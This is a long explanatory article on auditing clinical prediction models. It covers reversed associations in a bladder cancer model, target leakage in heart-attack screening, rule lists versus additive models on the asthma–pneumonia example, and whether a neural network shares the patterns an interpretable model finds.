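Carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form of the disease, lowered the predicted risk in nine out of ten tests. A clinic that used the model to plan check-ups could examine some of its most seriously ill patients least often.

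For stage, the model had reproduced a pattern in the data. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, where the tumour stays within the bladder lining, but in only 28.4% at the more advanced stage T1. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences in this trial, yet the model still reversed that input in 19.7% of tests, so some of its reversals were its own errors. Such errors are unsurprising with so few patients, since a model with 18 inputs would have needed 1,454 by a standard sample-size calculation.

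None of the usual summary measures revealed the reversals. The researchers trained a second model with monotonic constraints, which prevent the predicted risk from falling as any of the seven inputs gets worse. Its AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 for the original model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The constrained model barely used stage or carcinoma in situ and ranked patients equally well using the other inputs.

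Checking calibration revealed only that the original model predicted too many recurrences overall. The researchers corrected this with a standard method that applies the same rising curve to every prediction. This keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot correct an input that moves the prediction in the wrong direction. The calibration slope improved from 1.13 to the ideal value of 1.00, but the reversals remained.

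The signed SHAP values revealed the reversal, as the negative correlations in the table show, and plotting those values against tumour stage would have made it visible. The paper describes SHAP as unable to detect the problem, but that is true only of the usual importance plots. These rank inputs by the average size of their contributions, regardless of sign, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ reached the top ten.

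Checking the signs of a simple, readable model's weights against a textbook would have revealed it too. When the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same data, the weight for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 versions, and the weight for stage was negative in 41.

### Did treatment cause the reversal?

Abbas and colleagues think that patients with more advanced disease probably received stronger treatment, which prevented recurrences. The trial's treatment recommendations support this. *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs* (Cox, Saramago and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors were advised to give high-risk patients three years of maintenance treatment with BCG, an immunotherapy, and intermediate-risk patients six weekly doses of a chemotherapy drug. But these were only recommendations, and the bladder cancer study had no measure of treatment intensity independent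 enough of severity to test the explanation.

The trial's entry criteria could also have contributed to the reversal. Abbas and colleagues rule out selection bias because the reversal was present among all 472 patients, before they excluded anyone, but that shows only that their own exclusions didn't cause it. BOXIT took only patients at intermediate or high risk, so many patients with Ta tumours would have needed another risk factor to qualify, such as earlier recurrences. Cox and colleagues report that 51% of the intermediate-risk patients had a history of bladder cancer, compared with 28% of the high-risk patients. However, the models included the rate of earlier recurrences, which should have removed part of this effect.

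The pattern may not be unique to BOXIT, since T1 tumours also recurred less often than Ta tumours in PHOTO, another British trial. But the detailed results come from one small trial, and the researchers tested the models only on its patients. They call for validation on independent data before any clinical use.

Larger datasets do not remove the problem. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the stage gets worse. A neural network and an XGBoost model trained on the same data both violated this expectation, and their curves for stage looked very different. The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.77 with or without monotonic constraints.

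Accuracy measures can miss such associations for reasons other than treatment. Vallon and colleagues emphasise that a sensible model and an erratic one can get the same test score if they fit the data equally well. They compared constrained and unconstrained models on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy only with 100 or 200 patients. With more patients, the accuracy curves overlapped, but the models still made different predictions for individual patients.

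### When an improper input raises accuracy

Accuracy can also go up because an input is a consequence of the outcome, which is called target leakage. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using answers from 442,067 people in a 2022 American health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Published models of this kind are meant to find people who should see a doctor, and their reported AUC is often about 0.89.

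Two of the 39 inputs were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. Both often result from the medical care that follows a heart attack. The researchers trained ten kinds of model with and without these two inputs, including logistic regression, a neural network and a readable additive model. Every model had an AUC between 0.891 and 0.893 with the two inputs and lost about 0.05 when they were removed. The neural network fell from 0.893 to 0.843, and the additive model did almost the same, so the choice of model affected AUC far less than the two inputs did.

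A held-out test set cannot expose this, because its patients have the same revealing diagnoses in their records. The people a screening programme most needs to find do not yet have such a diagnosis, so the model would lose most of the extra accuracy on them.

The 0.05 is only a rough measure of leakage. Angina that comes before a heart attack is a legitimate warning sign, and a single survey cannot establish which came first. It is also debatable which inputs are improper. Removing earlier strokes lowered the AUC by about another 0.008, and the time since the last check-up stayed in the model, although a heart attack could affect that too. The survey also missed everyone whose heart attack was fatal or never diagnosed.

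The direction test would not have caught the angina input, because angina raises the predicted risk of a heart attack, as any cardiologist would expect. A readable model would show a large and plausible effect. To find this kind of flaw, an auditor has to check when each value was entered in the record and whether it would be known when the prediction is made.

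## Which interpretable models are used, and what does each reveal or hide?

Most audits of risk models use either rules or additive models. A rule picks out a group of patients and predicts what will happen to them, so a doctor can judge it without any statistics. An additive model gives every input its own curve, including inputs that a search for rules might skip. When rules hide a dangerous association, it is mostly because they leave it out. An additive model can spread the association over several curves, and one additive model can show it while another with nearly the same accuracy does not.

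### How a search for rules can miss asthma

The basic measures of a rule are its coverage, the share of patients who meet its conditions, and its error, the share of those patients for whom its prediction is wrong. The table shows a made-up group of 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,100 die.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, asthma | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Under 50, no asthma | 1,850 | 38 | 2.1% |
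| 50 or over, asthma | 250 | 22 | 8.8% |
| 50 or over, no asthma | 7,750 | 1,038 | 13.4% |

The rule "if the patient has asthma, predict survival" covers 400 patients (4%) and is wrong for 24 of them (6%). Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 11% of the time. In both age groups, patients with asthma die about a third less often than the others, so an audit of these data should identify asthma as a factor, but whether it does depends on how the program searches for rules.

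A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The learning program starts with all the patients and finds the question that best separates those who die from those who survive. It splits the patients by the answer and repeats the search in each group, until the groups are small or further questions stop helping. Each path through the finished tree is a rule. Here, asking whether a patient is under 50 removes about 19 times as much squared error as asking about asthma, because few patients have asthma. The tree therefore splits on age first. Within each age group, the program compares asthma with every other input again, and a tree small enough to read may stop growing before the program chooses asthma.

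An ordered rule list has the form "if this, predict that; otherwise, if this, predict that". Programs often build one by sequential covering, which means finding a good rule, setting aside the patients it covers, and searching for the next rule among the rest. Suppose the program keeps only rules with an error of at most 8%. Being under 50 predicts survival with an error of 2%, so that rule goes first. Among the remaining 8,000 patients, the asthma rule covers 250 and has an error of 8.8%, so the program discards it and asthma does not appear in the finished list. With a limit of 9%, the program would have kept the rule, but it would apply only to patients aged 50 or over, because each rule in a list applies only to patients whom the earlier rules do not cover.

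In an unordered rule set, a reader can check each rule without looking at the others. When a patient matches conflicting rules, the model must resolve the conflict, for example with a weighted vote, as in the 1990s pneumonia project. To keep such sets short, some programs limit how much the rules may overlap. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that repeatedly selects the rule with the widest coverage and drops any rule that overlaps too much with it. In the made-up data, 37.5% of the asthmatic patients are also under 50. With an overlap limit of 30%, the algorithm would select the rule for younger patients and drop the one for asthma.

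Rule sets can also leave most cases undescribed. Antony and colleagues tested several learners on ten public datasets and two on Alzheimer's disease. On average, the rules from RIPPER, a long-established sequential covering program, applied to only 31% of test cases. Those from IDS, a newer method designed to balance accuracy and readability, applied to 35%. The remaining cases got a default prediction that the rules don't explain, so an auditor reading the rules learns nothing specific about roughly two thirds of the cases. The study's new algorithms covered, on average, more than 2.5 times as many cases as IDS.

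When a search does find an odd group, a rule describes it clearly. One of Antony and colleagues' example rules predicts heart disease in patients over 41 who have no chest pain and whose heart rate peaks at 159 or less. A cardiologist would ask why the absence of chest pain should point to heart disease. Selection may explain it, because these patients had all had heart tests, and doctors may have sent those without pain for testing because of some other warning sign. An auditor can use the rule to pull the records of exactly the patients it covers. An additive model could show the effect of chest pain, but a combination of three conditions would need a term with three inputs, and most additive models stop at two.

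### Weighted rules

A large table has too many possible rules for a program to try them all. If all 46 inputs in the pneumonia data were yes-or-no questions, there would be 125,672 possible rules with up to three conditions and nearly 47 million with up to five. Inputs with many possible cut-offs, such as age, add far more. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) calls a full search generally infeasible for more than a few inputs. The paper's method, RuleFit, takes its candidate rules from decision trees instead.

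RuleFit first grows several hundred small trees, each on a random sample of the data. Every point in a tree below the top becomes a rule, so a tree with five end points supplies eight rules. All the rules then enter one regression:

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + a_K r_K(x)

Here r₁(x) is 1 if patient x meets the conditions of rule 1 and 0 otherwise, and a₁ is that rule's weight. The regression minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty, called the lasso, sets most weights to exactly zero. RuleFit also includes the original inputs in the regression, because approximating a straight line would take many rules.

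In tests on 100 simulated datasets, RuleFit was about as accurate as the best tree-based methods. But its 500 trees produced 5,000 rules, and typically about a tenth of them kept a nonzero weight, leaving around 500 to read. A later version, described in Fokkema's *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017), was more accurate than the original on four benchmark datasets and used fewer terms.

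An auditor with hundreds of rules to read will probably start with the most important ones. Friedman and Popescu define the importance of rule k as |a_k| × √(s_k(1 − s_k)), where a_k is the rule's weight and s_k is the share of patients it covers. Suppose a model on the log-odds scale gives asthma a weight of −0.47 and being under 50 a weight of −2.0, which is about what the made-up table implies. Asthma then has an importance of 0.09 and being under 50 has an importance of 0.80, so asthma would be far down the list.

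That ranking is an average over all patients, and 96% of them do not have asthma. The paper also defines importance for a single patient as |a_k| × |r_k(x) − s_k|. For a 70-year-old with asthma, this gives 0.45 for the asthma rule and 0.40 for the age rule, so the asthma rule matters more for that patient. An auditor can also average this measure over a chosen group. For a model meant to decide who can go home, the first group to look at is the patients with the lowest predicted risk.

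Overlapping rules can still mislead a reader who looks at only one of them. If "asthma" has a weight of −0.5 and "asthma and over 65" has a weight of +0.4, a 70-year-old with asthma gets a total of −0.1 from the two rules.

### How an additive model learns its curves

An additive model adds up terms instead of searching for groups. For a risk p, the version with pairs of inputs, called a GA2M, has the form:

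log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs, which software can draw as a heat map. Without the pairs, the model is a generalised additive model, or GAM. If every curve is also a straight line, it is a logistic regression. The explainable boosting machine is a widely used implementation of the GA2M.

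Older GAMs use splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. Explainable boosting machines build each curve from many small decision trees, each using only one input. They are trained by boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. Training begins by predicting the baseline risk for everyone, which is 11% in the made-up data. A patient who died then has an error of +0.89, and one who survived has an error of −0.11. Because 6% of asthmatic patients died, their average error is 0.06 − 0.11, or −0.05, so a tree for asthma lowers their prediction. The program adds a small fraction of this correction to the asthma curve, then fits a tree for the next input to the remaining errors. It cycles through the inputs until the predictions stop improving on patients left out of training.

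This procedure fits a term for asthma in every cycle, even though age would reduce the error much more. An additive model of the made-up data would therefore show that asthma lowers the log-odds by about 0.47, while the tree and the rule list might leave asthma out. An auditor who does not know what to look for has a strong reason to fit an additive model as well as rules.

The program then repeats the whole process on random subsamples of the patients and averages the resulting curves, which is called bagging. The spread between the curves gives rough error bars. This repetition takes a lot of computation, and Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) say in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that it makes it hard to know which inputs matter. They change the boosting step to average the trees instead of adding them up, so they can derive error bars mathematically.

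Pair terms are added last, and *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a quick test called FAST to choose them. FAST takes the errors left over by the single-input curves, cuts each of two inputs once to make four boxes, and uses the average error in each box as its prediction. The more this reduces the squared error, the higher the pair ranks. On simulated data with 10,000 rows and 11 true pairs, FAST put ten of the true pairs at the top of its ranking in about ten seconds, while the most accurate alternative took almost a week. FAST was much less reliable with 100 inputs, where it needed about a million rows to rank the 4,950 possible pairs well.

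Adding pairs made the models nearly as accurate as random forests, which combine hundreds of large trees. Across five datasets with numerical outcomes, the models with pairs had on average 16% less error than the plain GAM, and random forests had 17% less. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a spline-based GA2M on 300 tabular datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. However, that model includes a term for every pair of inputs, which would mean 1,035 surfaces for 46 inputs, so the result does not show that a model short enough to read would do as well.

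### How to read a term

An illustrative asthma term of −0.4 lowers an otherwise average patient's risk from the pneumonia baseline of 10% (log-odds of −2.2) to about 7%, a drop of 3 percentage points. For a much sicker patient whose other terms bring the total to 0, the same term lowers the risk from 50% to 40%, a drop of 10 points.

The software shifts every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. Otherwise, anyone could add 1 to the age curve and subtract 1 from the blood pressure curve without changing any prediction. Centring also means that the baseline matches the average risk and that removing a term does not push everyone's prediction up or down.

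Centering a graph so that its average across patients is zero affects how to read yes-or-no inputs. If 60% of patients have a condition that lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the graph shows −0.2 for those with the condition and +0.3 for those without. The effect is the gap between the two values, so an auditor who looks only at the −0.2 will underestimate it by more than half.

### The pneumonia data, twenty years later

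In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM and a GA2M to the 1990s pneumonia records and compared the two models' AUCs with those of three other kinds of model. They did the same for a much larger dataset on hospital readmission within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
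| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M was the most accurate model for pneumonia, though the differences are small. The comparison does not include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data. The GA2M therefore achieved most of that improvement while remaining readable. It has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs.

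Asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that treatment also explains the links with lung disease and chest pain, and they recommend investigating this before changing the terms. Caruana's slides for a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), list heart disease instead of chronic lung disease, so the accounts differ slightly on what the rules had missed.

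The reason they missed it is unknown. Stronger rules may have displaced the rules for these conditions, as happens with asthma in the made-up example. The rule learner could also have produced them among its hundreds of rules without anyone noticing.

The age curve shows detail that the older models could not. Predicted risk jumps at 67 and again at about 86. For the 1990s logistic regression, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges, including 64–68 and 84–88. Each jump falls inside one of these ranges, where that model treats all ages the same. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the experts' ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

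The jump at 67 has fairly narrow error bars, so it may be real. The researchers suggest that retirement could change how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. This is a guess, since the data contain no variable for retirement.

One of the pair terms combines age and cancer. Predicted risk falls with age among patients with cancer but rises with age among those without it. The researchers attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers. A plain GAM could not show the reversal because it would have to use the same age curve for both groups.

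### A model with 4,456 terms

The readmission data contain 3,956 inputs, including test results, drugs and summaries of doctors' notes. The hospital supplied records of 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 from the following year for testing. As the table shows, the GA2M almost exactly matched boosted trees. It took two to three days to train on ten computers.

The finished model has 4,456 terms, and reading them all at one minute each would take 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk of readmission. For a patient with a predicted risk of about 93%, the six largest contributions come from drugs used to treat cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together they add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7.

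The paper prints the terms that raise each patient's risk the most. This is a good way to explain one prediction, but it is less suitable for an audit. An association like the one for asthma lowers risk, so it would be at the opposite end of the list. An auditor looking for patients wrongly predicted to be at low risk should start from that end. Even then, a term that affects only a rare group will not appear unless the auditor picks a patient from that group.

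The model also contains at least one strange association with a harmless explanation. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many of the patients with that many visits are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week, so they already receive regular care.

### When inputs overlap

For another high-risk patient in the readmission data, the four largest terms are the number of hospital stays ever, in the past 12 months, in the past 6 months and in the past 3 months. All four measure much the same thing. Each contributes between 0.21 and 0.31, and together they add 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. A model could split up a dangerous association in the same way. If a table recorded asthma as a diagnosis, an inhaler prescription and a visit to a lung clinic, each curve might show a reduction in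 risk too small for anyone to question.

Overlap can also shift the whole effect to the wrong input. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depends directly on three inputs. One of these, X₅, is almost exactly the square of X₃, an input with no direct effect. An additive model with the three correct inputs had an average test error of 0.528. With X₃ in place of X₅, the error was 0.539. This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the test scores hardly show which model uses the correct inputs.

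Some methods deal with this by removing overlapping inputs, which makes the graphs cleaner and more stable. But Zhang and colleagues point out that if two inputs are identical, the choice of which to keep is arbitrary. An auditor should therefore find out which inputs the developers removed before concluding that the model ignores them.

Pair terms add another ambiguity. Caruana shows in his slides that the effect of age can move from the age curve to the surface for age and cancer without changing any prediction. GA2M software limits this by fitting the single-variable curves first, then fitting the pair terms to what is left.

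### Missing values coded as normal

In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) fitted an explainable boosting machine to the pneumonia records. These records use 0 for a heart rate that was normal or unmeasured, so the model had no data between about 40 and 120. Its heart-rate term was −0.04 at 0 and +0.22 throughout the empty range. For an otherwise average patient, the predicted risk is therefore about 9.6% if nobody enters the heart rate and 12.2% if someone enters a healthy 72.

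Smoother curves would not solve the problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their spline model lost less accuracy than boosted trees in regions without training data. But the recorded heart rates on either side of this gap are dangerously low or high, so a smooth curve between them would also overstate healthy patients' risk. A rule might expose the error sooner. "If the heart rate is below 10, predict survival" is absurd enough that a reader would check how the hospital had recorded the data.

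Filling in missing values with the average causes a different error. In a set of intensive care records, 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Doctors often skip the test when a patient seems to be breathing well. The missing values had been replaced with the average, 323.6, which indicates impaired lungs. The model learned that patients at this value do well, so its risk curve dips sharply there. A patient with a real reading of 323 would get a risk estimate that is too low.

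Chen and colleagues also tried more advanced methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other results. These spread the healthy patients over a wide range of low P/F values, so the model underestimated the risk for more of the patients with bad lungs. The error was also harder to see because it no longer appeared as a dip at a single value. A separate code for "not measured" is better for an audit because the model can then give those patients their own value on the graph. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) also proves that filling in every missing value, even correctly, can make predictions worse, because the lack of a measurement can itself be informative.

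### Equal accuracy, different curves

The algorithm that fits an additive model also affects the shape of its curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several such algorithms on ten datasets. One contained records of 6,172 Florida defendants from the debate over COMPAS, the risk score for re-offending. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a boosted-tree model showed almost none, although its AUC was nearly the same (0.745 against 0.743).

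At each step, the boosted-tree model in this comparison updated whichever input's curve would reduce the error most, rather than cycling through the inputs, so inputs that overlapped with stronger ones got little or no weight. Such a model can capture the effect of race through other inputs while the race curve stays flat. A standard explainable boosting machine, which cycles through all the inputs, did show an effect of race on the same data. A cycling algorithm is therefore a better choice for auditing bias, because a flat race curve from a non-cycling one is weak evidence that race does not matter.

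Chang and colleagues used fitted models to generate new outcomes for real patients, then checked how well each algorithm recovered the known curves behind those outcomes. They repeated this with five kinds of generating model and recorded each algorithm's worst score, where 0 meant its curves were the furthest from the truth of any algorithm's and 100 meant they were the closest. On the pneumonia data, splines scored 3.6, the explainable boosting machine scored 40, and a method that favours flat steps scored 64. Accuracy was a poor guide to which curves to believe, since splines and the explainable boosting machine had nearly equal AUCs on the real outcomes (0.852 and 0.853).

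The paper recommends boosted trees, partly because they can show sudden changes. In intensive care data, boosted trees showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225, which splines smoothed away. The researchers think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. If so, the dips reveal confounding by treatment. But in a simulation where the true curve was smooth, boosted trees still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The dips in the intensive care data could therefore be partly artefacts, as could the jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

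One way to check a suspicious curve is to compare many models that fit the data about equally well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* describes how to find such models, and the 2023 paper plots 100 of them for intensive care data, each with a loss within 1% of the best. Many of the curves follow the same general pattern, but some differ. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts a collection like this instead of a single model. If asthma lowers the predicted risk in all 100 models, the finding is probably not an accident of fitting, though it could still be due to treatment.

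Explanations from equally good models tend to agree more as the training set grows, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). However, a large dataset may still contain few patients with a rare condition, and the part of the curve that covers them can remain uncertain.

The check is harder with rule lists. For some problems, researchers can now list every near-best decision tree or represent the whole set of near-best additive models, but *VAR* (2025) notes that they have only partial samples of near-best rule lists. If asthma is missing from every list in a sample, the search may not have reached the lists that contain it.

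## If the interpretable model learned it, did the neural network learn it too?

If a pattern is strong and no other input provides the same information, the neural network probably learned it too. But an interpretable model fitted to the recorded outcomes cannot confirm this, because two models can be equally accurate and depend on different inputs. The network may also have learned combinations of inputs that the simpler model cannot express. An auditor who can run the network can check directly by changing an input and seeing how the prediction changes.

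### From the rule to the network

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues infer that because the association had turned up in the rules, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In slides from 2017, Caruana wrote only that the network "probably did, too". Lee and colleagues, retelling the story in 2022, state as fact that the network had learned the rule. None of these accounts reports a direct test of the network, so the evidence supports only "probably".

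Inferring that the neural network learned a pattern because an interpretable model did assumes that the pattern is strong in the records, that the network is flexible enough to fit it, and that fitting it makes the network more accurate. The flexibility assumption is the easiest to accept, since even a small network can lower every asthmatic patient's predicted risk by a fixed amount. The rule linking asthma to lower risk would be weak evidence of a strong pattern on its own, because the rule learner produced 738 rules and could keep one that covered a single new patient. But logistic regression and the later additive model found the same association, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

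Learning a pattern may improve a network's accuracy very little. In the previous section's made-up data, 400 of 10,000 patients have asthma, and they die about a third less often than other patients in their age group. Networks that predict probabilities are usually trained to minimise log loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to what happened. A model that uses only the two age groups has a total log loss of about 3,325 on these patients, and adding asthma lowers it to about 3,322, or by 0.08%. Training would normally capture some of that gain, but developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting. A network could score almost as well with a much weaker asthma effect, or none.

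A network does not automatically learn everything that a simpler model has learned. Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained new networks on the pneumonia records in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018). Their best network had two layers of 512 units and an AUC of 0.822. Logistic regression had reached 0.843 on the same records in 2015, although the two studies may have split the patients differently.

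### Equally good models that differ inside

For many datasets, many different models are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after an Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different models to one dataset. Both models pass the standard checks but lead to different conclusions about how the outcome comes about.

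The same essay argues that on most tabular data with noisy outcomes, very simple models perform about as well as complicated ones. This helps anyone who wants a readable model, but it makes it harder to infer what a neural network learned from what an interpretable model learned. If very different models can perform equally well, their good scores don't show that they share any particular association.

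The corresponding problem in a training procedure is underspecification, which means that the procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) warn in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such models can behave very differently once people start using them.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the Rashomon effect into something an auditor can calculate. They start with a class of models F, such as all linear models, and a reference model f_ref. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss, or average error, is at most ε above that of the reference:

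R(ε) = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε}

They then measure how much each model depends on a given input. Scrambling the input, for example by giving each patient another patient's value, removes its information about the outcome. Model reliance is the ratio of the losses:

MR(f) = loss of f with the input scrambled / loss of f with the input intact

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set. If even the lowest value is above 1, every near-best model in the class relies on the input. Saying that the network had "certainly" learned the asthma association would require a result like this for a class that includes the network.

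The made-up data do not meet that standard. The model that uses age and asthma has a reliance on asthma of about 1.002, compared with exactly 1 for the model that uses age alone. The age-only model's loss is only 0.08% higher, well within the 1% tolerance used for the set of 100 additive models in the previous section, so it counts as near-best even though it ignores asthma. It is unknown whether the real pneumonia records would give the same result, partly because the published accounts do not give the number of patients with asthma.

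Fisher and colleagues can calculate the range for linear models and for flexible kernel models, but they describe doing so for neural networks as an open problem. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary re-offending score, by finding kernel models that predicted the score well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. That conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of the well-performing kernel models relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does. An auditor who applies a finding from an outcome model to a neural network makes a similar assumption, with only one model to support it.

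### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a hospital records asthma in one column and an inhaler prescription in another, and every patient in the training data has both or neither. Patients with both have log-odds of death 0.6 lower than otherwise similar patients with neither. The data determine only the sum of the two columns' weights, so all three models below fit equally well. Each gives a patient with neither entry a 10.0% risk of death.

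| Model | Weight on asthma | Weight on inhaler | Risk with both | Risk with asthma only | Risk with inhaler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| B | 0 | −0.6 | 5.7% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| C | +0.4 | −1.0 | 5.7% | 14.2% | 3.9% |

No test on patients from the same records can distinguish these models. They disagree only when a patient has one entry without the other, such as a new diagnosis but no prescription yet. A lung specialist who checked only the asthma weight would reject model A and approve model C. Caruana makes the same point in his slides with larger numbers, where a total weight of 10 could be split into 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 100 and −90.

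The random weights at the start of training can determine how a trained model splits the effect. Because the two inputs always have the same value, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If a logistic regression starts with +0.7 on asthma and −0.7 on the inhaler, each weight has to fall by 0.3 to bring the sum to −0.6, which gives +0.4 and −1.0, the weights in model C. The same thing happens to the two inputs' weights into each unit of a network. Some developers add a penalty on large weights, which pulls the two towards an equal split.

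All three models still predict a 5.7% risk for patients with both entries, so a hospital using any of them for admissions would treat those patients as low-risk. It is therefore safer to assume that the neural network shares a finding about a group of patients (the model gives asthmatics a low risk) than a finding about an input (the asthma entry lowers the prediction). The finding about the group matters more for deciding whether the model is safe to use, but the finding about the input matters for repairs. Setting the asthma weight to zero would change nothing in model B, and in model C it would lower the predicted risk for patients with both entries from 5.7% to 3.9%.

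### What recent comparisons have found

No published study seems to have counted how often a neural network shares an interpretable model's implausible associations, but several recent ones measure something similar.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares networks that differ in only one source of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the random switching-off of units. The researchers trained 100 networks for each setting. On tabular data, the starting weights mattered most. Networks with different starting weights generally disagreed more often on individual cases, and they had less overlap in the inputs that attribution methods ranked as most important.

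So a finding may not carry over even from a network to a retrained copy. However, the tabular tasks were recognising spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, which are very different from predicting hospital deaths. The overlap measure also ignores whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, which is what matters for the asthma association.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that when linear, tree-based and neural models make the same prediction, attribution methods give systematically different reasons for it depending on the type of model. In one example, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk. The main factor is prior convictions in the boosted-tree model, with 38% of the attribution, and age in the logistic regression, with 42%.

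An input can account for different shares of two models' predictions and still push both in the same direction, so these results don't show that only one of the models would have the asthma association. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with nearly identical accuracy had attributions of opposite sign for the same input, and no diagnostic could predict when this would happen.

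There is also evidence that associations often carry over between models. In the bladder cancer study, logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees all showed the same reversed effects, although none is a neural network. In the heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the readable additive model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on other tables.

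If an interpretable model finds a strong association and no other input carries the same information, an auditor can reasonably expect the neural network to have learned it too. That inference is much weaker for small effects and for groups of inputs that carry overlapping information. Software that automatically tries many models and returns the best one tends to hide this uncertainty. According to *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), no existing package of this kind measures how much the explanations of its near-best models differ.

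### What the interpretable model cannot express

The inference can also fail in the opposite direction, when the interpretable model looks sensible but the network has learned something dangerous. A network isn't restricted to the additive structure that, according to *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), makes generalised additive models readable but limits their flexibility.

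Suppose asthmatic patients who arrive through the emergency department go straight to intensive care, while those who arrive by other routes get ordinary treatment. In the records, asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 in the first group and raises them by 0.6 in the second. If the risk of death without asthma is 10%, it is 5.7% for asthmatic emergency patients and 16.8% for other asthmatics. A network can learn both effects. An additive model without pair terms has to use one asthma term for everyone, and if the two groups are the same size, that term is close to zero. An auditor would see no sign in it that the network predicts a dangerously low risk for asthmatic emergency patients.

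A model with pair terms could show the problem if the software chose the right pair, but it would miss effects that depend on three or more inputs together. Caruana gives parity as the extreme case. With three yes-or-no inputs, the outcome occurs when an odd number of them are "yes". If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", knowing one or two of them doesn't help predict the outcome. A model with every possible curve and pair term would therefore be flat, while a network could predict the outcome perfectly. Hospital records are unlikely to contain exact parity, but three inputs can easily matter together, as when two drugs are dangerous in combination only for patients with kidney failure.

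If the network is clearly more accurate than the interpretable model, it has probably learned something that the interpretable model lacks, so the auditor should not be reassured by finding no problems in the outcome model. Equal accuracy is more encouraging, but the network could still have learned a different pattern that affects only a rare group, since this would barely change its accuracy.

### Testing the network itself

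The most direct way to find out what a network does with an input is to change that input and run the network again. Partial dependence does this for a whole dataset. For input j and a chosen value z, it is the average prediction when every patient's value of that input is replaced by z:

PD_j(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ with input j set to z)

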